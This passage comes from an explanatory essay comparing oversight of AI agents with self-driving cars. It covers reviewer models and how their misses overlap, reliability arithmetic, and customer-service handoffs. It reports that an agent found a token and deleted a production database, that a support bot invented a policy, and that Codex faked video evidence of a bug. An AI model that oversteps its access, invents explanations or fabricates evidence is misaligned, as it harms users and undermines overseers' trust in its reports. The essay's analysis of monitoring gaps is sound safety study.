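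Some approval prompts are also nearly impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effects clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

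The more work agents do, the less attention each action gets. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, agents' interactive working hours at the company were six times employees' hours. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, which puts pressure on people to approve faster or on developers to make agents ask less often.

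Careful attention doesn't guarantee an independent opinion either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts work with an agent. At each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. On the analytical decisions, the analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A person's agreement can therefore be weak evidence that the agent chose well, although the trial doesn't show that the analysts would have missed a clear error, since both options were defensible.

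### When one model checks another

Developers have responded by letting a second model handle most of these approvals. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists automatic review as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal. By default, a person must still approve certain actions, such as deleting critical folders.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a similar system. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that its reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how much danger the system prevents. Cursor tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from its own staff's work and on invented dangerous cases, but Gomes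 and McPeak don't give the share of dangerous actions it missed.

Anthropic reports that its reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any danger that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

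In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

A second check adds much less protection if it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose an agent attempts a destructive action once in 10,000 actions, and the reviewer misses 10% of these attempts. Then one destructive action gets through per 100,000 actions. But suppose half the attempts happen because a live database has a name that makes it look like a test copy, and the reviewer sees the same name and approves them all. If the reviewer still misses 10% of the rest, it misses 55% overall, and 5.5 destructive actions get through per 100,000 actions.

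The overlap is probably larger when the two models are closely related. OpenAI's reviewer is another Codex agent, and Anthropic's is another Claude model. Anthropic reduces one kind of overlap by showing its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so the agent can't persuade it with a bad argument. But the reviewer then can't tell whether, for instance, the agent looked up a job number or invented it. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their reviewer sees only requests to leave the sandbox, so it misses anything harmful inside it.

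A person may also miss the same dangerous commands as the reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's. Combining the testers' judgement with the reviewer's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89% to only 89.6%.

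### The deleted production database

On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, and the agent used it to send a deletion command to Railway's API, the interface that programs use. The deletion took effect immediately, whereas customers who deleted the same data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

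The backups also appeared to be gone, but Railway recovered the data. It then extended the same 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and added a delay before backups are deleted. Railway (2026) says the change protects against "a runaway script or an overeager agent".

Railway already knew that deletions through its API were immediate and permanent. The documentation said so, and an employee had explained it in *Postgress volume lost* after another customer lost data on April 13. People who write scripts can be expected to read that warning, but an agent looking for a quick way to finish a task may never see it.

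The delay is a good repair because it works whatever the reason for the deletion. Neither the agent nor a reviewer has to recognise the rare situation first, although someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. The delay can't help with a leaked password, and it protects only data on Railway. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports a later case involving links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. An agent that deletes what looks like a local folder may delete files somewhere else.

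### When a customer needs a person

Customers often can't tell whether an agent's answer about a refund is correct, so companies usually limit customer-service agents to certain topics and actions and set rules for when to hand a conversation to human staff. A typical agent does so if the customer asks for a person, if the company has listed the subject as one for staff (such as fraud or a legal threat), or if the agent can't find an answer. The conversation then joins a queue, often with a summary so that the customer doesn't have to start again.

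As with cars, handing off to a person works only if the agent detects that it needs help. In April 2025, some Cursor users kept getting logged out. The company's AI support agent told them this was due to a policy of one device per subscription, but no such policy existed. A new fault had led users to ask a question the agent couldn't answer, and it invented an explanation instead of passing the question to a person.

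Such failures can also count as successes in a company's figures. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, reported an average resolution rate of about two-thirds in late 2025. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after the last answer without asking for more help. Suppose 30 customers out of 100 confirm and 37 leave. If a quarter of those 37 gave up or believed a wrong answer, the agent resolved about 58 conversations, not 67.

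Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used a looser measure. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

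In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said calls were increasing and team leaders were having to answer phones. The bank cancelled the cuts in August and apologised.

These two cases don't show how often companies misjudge the number of people they still need. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which drew on interviews at 58 companies, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. A company that has hired fewer people can correct a mistake by hiring more, without a public reversal.

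## Whether the experience of driving carries over to general agents

People who expect agents to need human help for a long time often point to self-driving cars. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode in an early Waymo car in about 2014. It drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview, Karpathy said that self-driving still wasn't finished, and that agents would take about a decade to become good enough to use like employees.

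### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the slow work of making a demonstration reliable a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine. Each further nine, to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work again. Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, applies the same rule to coding agents. He thinks the step from 90% to 99% misleads people because it looks small but requires removing nine out of ten failures.

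Karpathy roughly recalls Tesla gaining two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would need another five to seven and a half years to reach 99.99%.

The rule summarises engineers' experience rather than measurements. It may be too optimistic, because with a heavy tail of β = 2, each further nine of reliability takes 100 times as much data. A system can then gain nines at a steady pace only while its data grows exponentially. A fleet whose total mileage grew tenfold every year would gain a nine every two years, but progress would slow sharply if the fleet stopped growing.

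Agents seem to be improving much faster than that, since their time horizon, the length of task they complete 50% of the time, has recently doubled every 3.6 months. But the horizon doesn't directly measure the failure rate on a fixed task. On the survival curve that Ord slightly prefers, with k at about 0.6, cutting that rate tenfold requires a horizon about 46 times as long (10 to the power 1/0.6), which takes five and a half doublings, or about 20 months. On METR's own curve, it takes roughly 11 months. Both estimates assume that the recent pace continues. They suggest that agents are gaining nines at one to three times Tesla's pace, a much smaller advantage than the growth in time horizons implies.

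Karpathy has since become far more positive about coding agents, a change that The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* calls a dramatic reversal. Willison (2026) quotes him as writing in February that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In May he joined Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He had clearly underestimated how soon agents would be useful to programmers. But an agent that "basically works" may have only one or two nines of reliability, so his change of mind doesn't refute the march of nines.

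### Kapoor and Narayanan's argument

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. As Thompson (2026) summarises it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" treats AI as a technology like electricity, the car and the internet. They separate three stages: researchers improve a model, companies turn it into products, and people and institutions change how they work to use it. The first stage can go very fast while the others lag behind. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to come "over decades".

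Part of their evidence comes from medicine. Prospect reports that they studied hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, and that these systems often failed in real use. Their other example is self-driving, where unusual situations made development much slower than people had expected.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* came out in September 2025, partly because disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had made the original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, more popular. The guide calls this strange and argues that a single product release shouldn't change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, one very good release wouldn't refute the essay's view, although a long run of them might.

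They then helped to measure the gap in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). The conference version extends the tests to models from mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Reliability still lagged behind accuracy. The models' stated confidence matched their results much better than before, and they broke fewer rules, but they were hardly more consistent from one attempt to the next.

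A flat score for consistent outcomes doesn't show that users meet as many failures as they did two years ago. The score is (2p − 1)², where p is an agent's success rate on one task. An agent that always fails the task gets a perfect 1, and an agent that succeeds nine times in ten gets 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues chose this measure to keep reliability separate from ability, but it means that a model can fail much less often while its consistency falls.

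The paper also explains that coding assistants spread quickly despite their faults because a person checks the work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a good assistant but unacceptable when working unsupervised. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that reliability lags behind capability but thinks Kapoor and Narayanan understate AI's impact. Both views could be right, since a technology can change a profession while still needing people to supervise it.

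### What makes digital work easier

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, gave Karpathy several reasons to expect agents to spread faster than self-driving cars. One was that developers of the cars had spent years on basic perception and common sense, which language models now have. He suggested that putting an agent into a new kind of job might therefore be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy replied that current models still had many gaps and that he didn't know how much they really provided without further work.

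Patel also pointed out that a car has to react almost at once, which limits the size of the model it can run. An agent preparing an invoice can use a much larger model, think for ten minutes, or wait overnight for a person to answer. This clearly favours agents. A car would travel 20 metres during slow written reasoning, but the same delay has almost no effect on an agent's work. An agent can also usually stop without causing harm, whereas a stopped car can block an ambulance. The advantage disappears when the agent runs something that can't wait, such as a hospital's network during an attack.

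Copying a software agent is also cheap, as Patel noted, whereas every additional robotaxi needs a car. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical, because software can be changed so quickly. This also makes many mistakes reversible. Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible supports this, but that average doesn't show how much harm the worst actions could do. Karpathy thinks the possible harm from a software failure is "almost unbounded", and gives the example of leaking hundreds of millions of Social Security numbers, which no backup can undo.

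The strongest argument for a faster path for general agents is that they can practise. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy predicts that AI will first automate tasks that it can restart after a failure, attempt many times and have scored by a program. Developers can therefore collect millions of failures at little cost. Koopman says that fixing problems as they appeared may have been enough in the early days of aviation and robotaxis, but that aviation could never have reached its present safety by waiting for planes to crash. Developers of coding agents, by contrast, can let thousands of them fail in a sandbox every night.

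Repairs are also quicker to confirm. The 30,000 clean encounters that took 15 weeks in the school bus illustration would take three days at 10,000 relevant tasks a day. But this works only if something reliably detects the fault.

That condition also affects the evidence of rapid progress. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that AI will solve tasks that are easy to check, and notes that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check because those without clear right answers struggle to become popular. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* adds that verification could prove harder than training the models.

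Even code can be checked only partly by automatic tests. Karpathy's *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which he had a model write from a talk he gave, describes a fault in an app he built with an agent. The agent wrote code that matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, which fails when someone pays with one address and logs in with another. A test that used the same address for both would pass, so automatic tests would catch the fault only if someone had already thought of the rare case.

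### AI that repairs its own failures

Agents that can write code may be able to shorten the march of nines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If each nine took the same amount of work and people did that work eight times as fast, a nine that took Tesla two years would take three months. But the volume of code is a poor measure of that work, much of which is finding out what went wrong and checking that the fix didn't break anything else.

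Even people who expect AI to meaningfully speed up its own development disagree about how much. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo gives a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil gives about 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

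Boris Tane has started a company to put agents on call for software failures. The agents would investigate every alarm, fix what they could and wake a person only for something new. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, treats this as a form of automatic control and expects it to cause new kinds of incident, because he considers agents the most complex software anyone has built. Tane's plan would probably remove a lot of routine work, but the person on call would then get only the strangest failures and have less practice with ordinary ones.

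### What makes digital work harder

Karpathy thinks software engineering may be harder than driving in some ways, because driving is only one of thousands of things people do. That breadth is a problem for an agent meant to do whatever an employee might do, but much less so for an agent with one job. Handling refunds for a single shop is narrower than driving through a city, and the shop can choose which requests the agent receives. Even there, ordinary variety can cause trouble. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well when tools returned errors, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, much as one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan".

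Adversaries are also a bigger problem for agents than for cars. People can put a traffic cone on a robotaxi or wear a T-shirt with a stop sign, but they have to be near the car. An attacker can send messages to an agent from another country and automatically try thousands of versions, so the rarity of a failure no longer gives its usual protection. If one message in a million makes an agent reveal private data, ordinary customers may not send it for years, but an attacker who makes a million random attempts has a 63% chance of finding it. Angell and colleagues' tests with reworded requests suggest that a deliberate search can be far quicker than random attempts. The reliability study excludes attacks, so its results don't measure this risk.

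Identical copies of an agent can fail together, as Waymo's cars did at closed freeway lanes. A fault in a popular language model could affect thousands of companies at once, and their fallback systems may run on the same model. But a single update can repair all the copies. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly someone notices the fault, and there are no public figures on this for agents.

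The human standard of reliability is lower for most office work than for driving. Patel puts the average driver at one mistake in 400,000 miles. At 25 mph, that is 16,000 hours of driving, or about eight years of full-time work. No employer expects a clerk to go eight years without a mistake, so an agent that matched a clerk would need several fewer nines of reliability than a car. This is a good reason to expect some jobs to be automated sooner than driving was. But agents may also get through work much faster than a clerk. A thousand agents, each working at one person's speed, would complete those 16,000 hours in 16 hours.

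### Ten failures a day

The number of people an agent needs depends on how many tasks it does as well as its success rate. Suppose a company's agents do 10,000 tasks a day and succeed at 99.9% of them. That leaves ten failures a day. If the company raises the success rate to 99.99% but also increases the work to 100,000 tasks a day, it still has ten failures a day.

If software detects all ten and a person needs 15 minutes to put each one right, the company needs only two and a half hours of work a day. The table changes one assumption at a time:

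| How the company finds failures | Time to resolve each | Human work per day | Failures missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detects all of them | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | 0 |
| Software detects all of them | 4 hours | 40 hours | 0 |
| Software detects nine in ten, with false alarms on 1% of good tasks | 15 minutes | 7.7 hours | 1 |
| People check every task | 15 minutes | 169 hours | 0 |

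The third row assumes that a person spends three minutes examining each of the 109 alarms, 100 of which are false. The last row assumes one minute of review for each of the 10,000 tasks and reviewers who never miss a failure. This requires about 21 people working eight-hour days, although the agents fail as often as in the first row. Checking a random 5% of tasks would take one person a full day and find, on average, one failure every two days.

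Whether the failures are worth looking for depends on how much they cost. If each of the ten daily failures costs $10, the company loses $100 a day and might reasonably employ nobody to look for them. If one failure in 100 costs $1 million, a failure that expensive will happen about every ten days, and the average loss will be $100,000 a day. The company should then pay for checks or keep the agents away from tasks where such a failure could happen.

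If the ten failures were detected, random and harmless, a second attempt at each would leave only one failure every 100 days.

An agent can also make its mistakes harder to detect. In Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, OpenAI's Codex had to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. It produced a convincing video in which the feature worked before one change and failed after it. When Luu repeated the test by hand, the bug wasn't there. Codex had made the video in an artificial environment designed to produce the failure. Its next answer was correct, and Luu says the agent still saved a huge amount of time. The retry took little effort, but it happened only because a person had become suspicious of evidence that looked fine.

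### Three meanings of "without humans"

Claims that a system works without people can mean different things. In the weakest sense, a person does not take part in every decision. Waymo's cars meet this standard because they make most of their decisions without help. So do customer-service agents that answer directly and coding agents that run with automatic review. Karpathy objected in the interview that with robotaxis "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight. He admitted that he did not know how Waymo's system works, but the seven companies' later letters to Senator Markey confirmed that they all have people available to help.

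A stronger meaning is that nobody is on call. Some agents run like this when their work can wait. If a coding agent gets stuck overnight, it can shut down, and the developer finds the unfinished task in the morning. The company has routed around the failure by accepting a delay. A robotaxi service can't do that with a car stuck in a junction, and Koopman expects large services to need remote assistants for a long time. Tane's plan would also keep someone on call, because its agents still page a person for anything new. None of the robotaxi services or agents described here does urgent, consequential work at scale with nobody on call.

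At the third and strongest stage, which no deployed system has reached, no person is responsible for the system's limits and repairs. People currently decide which roads a car may use or which files an agent may delete, investigate failures and answer for the harm. Waymo's staff and a state regulator did this work after the company's cars drove through closed freeway lanes. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes Karpathy telling programmers who use agents that "you're still responsible for your software just as before". Anthropic says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. Even if it becomes able to, deciding how much harm is acceptable and who pays for it is not a technical job like finding and repairing faults.
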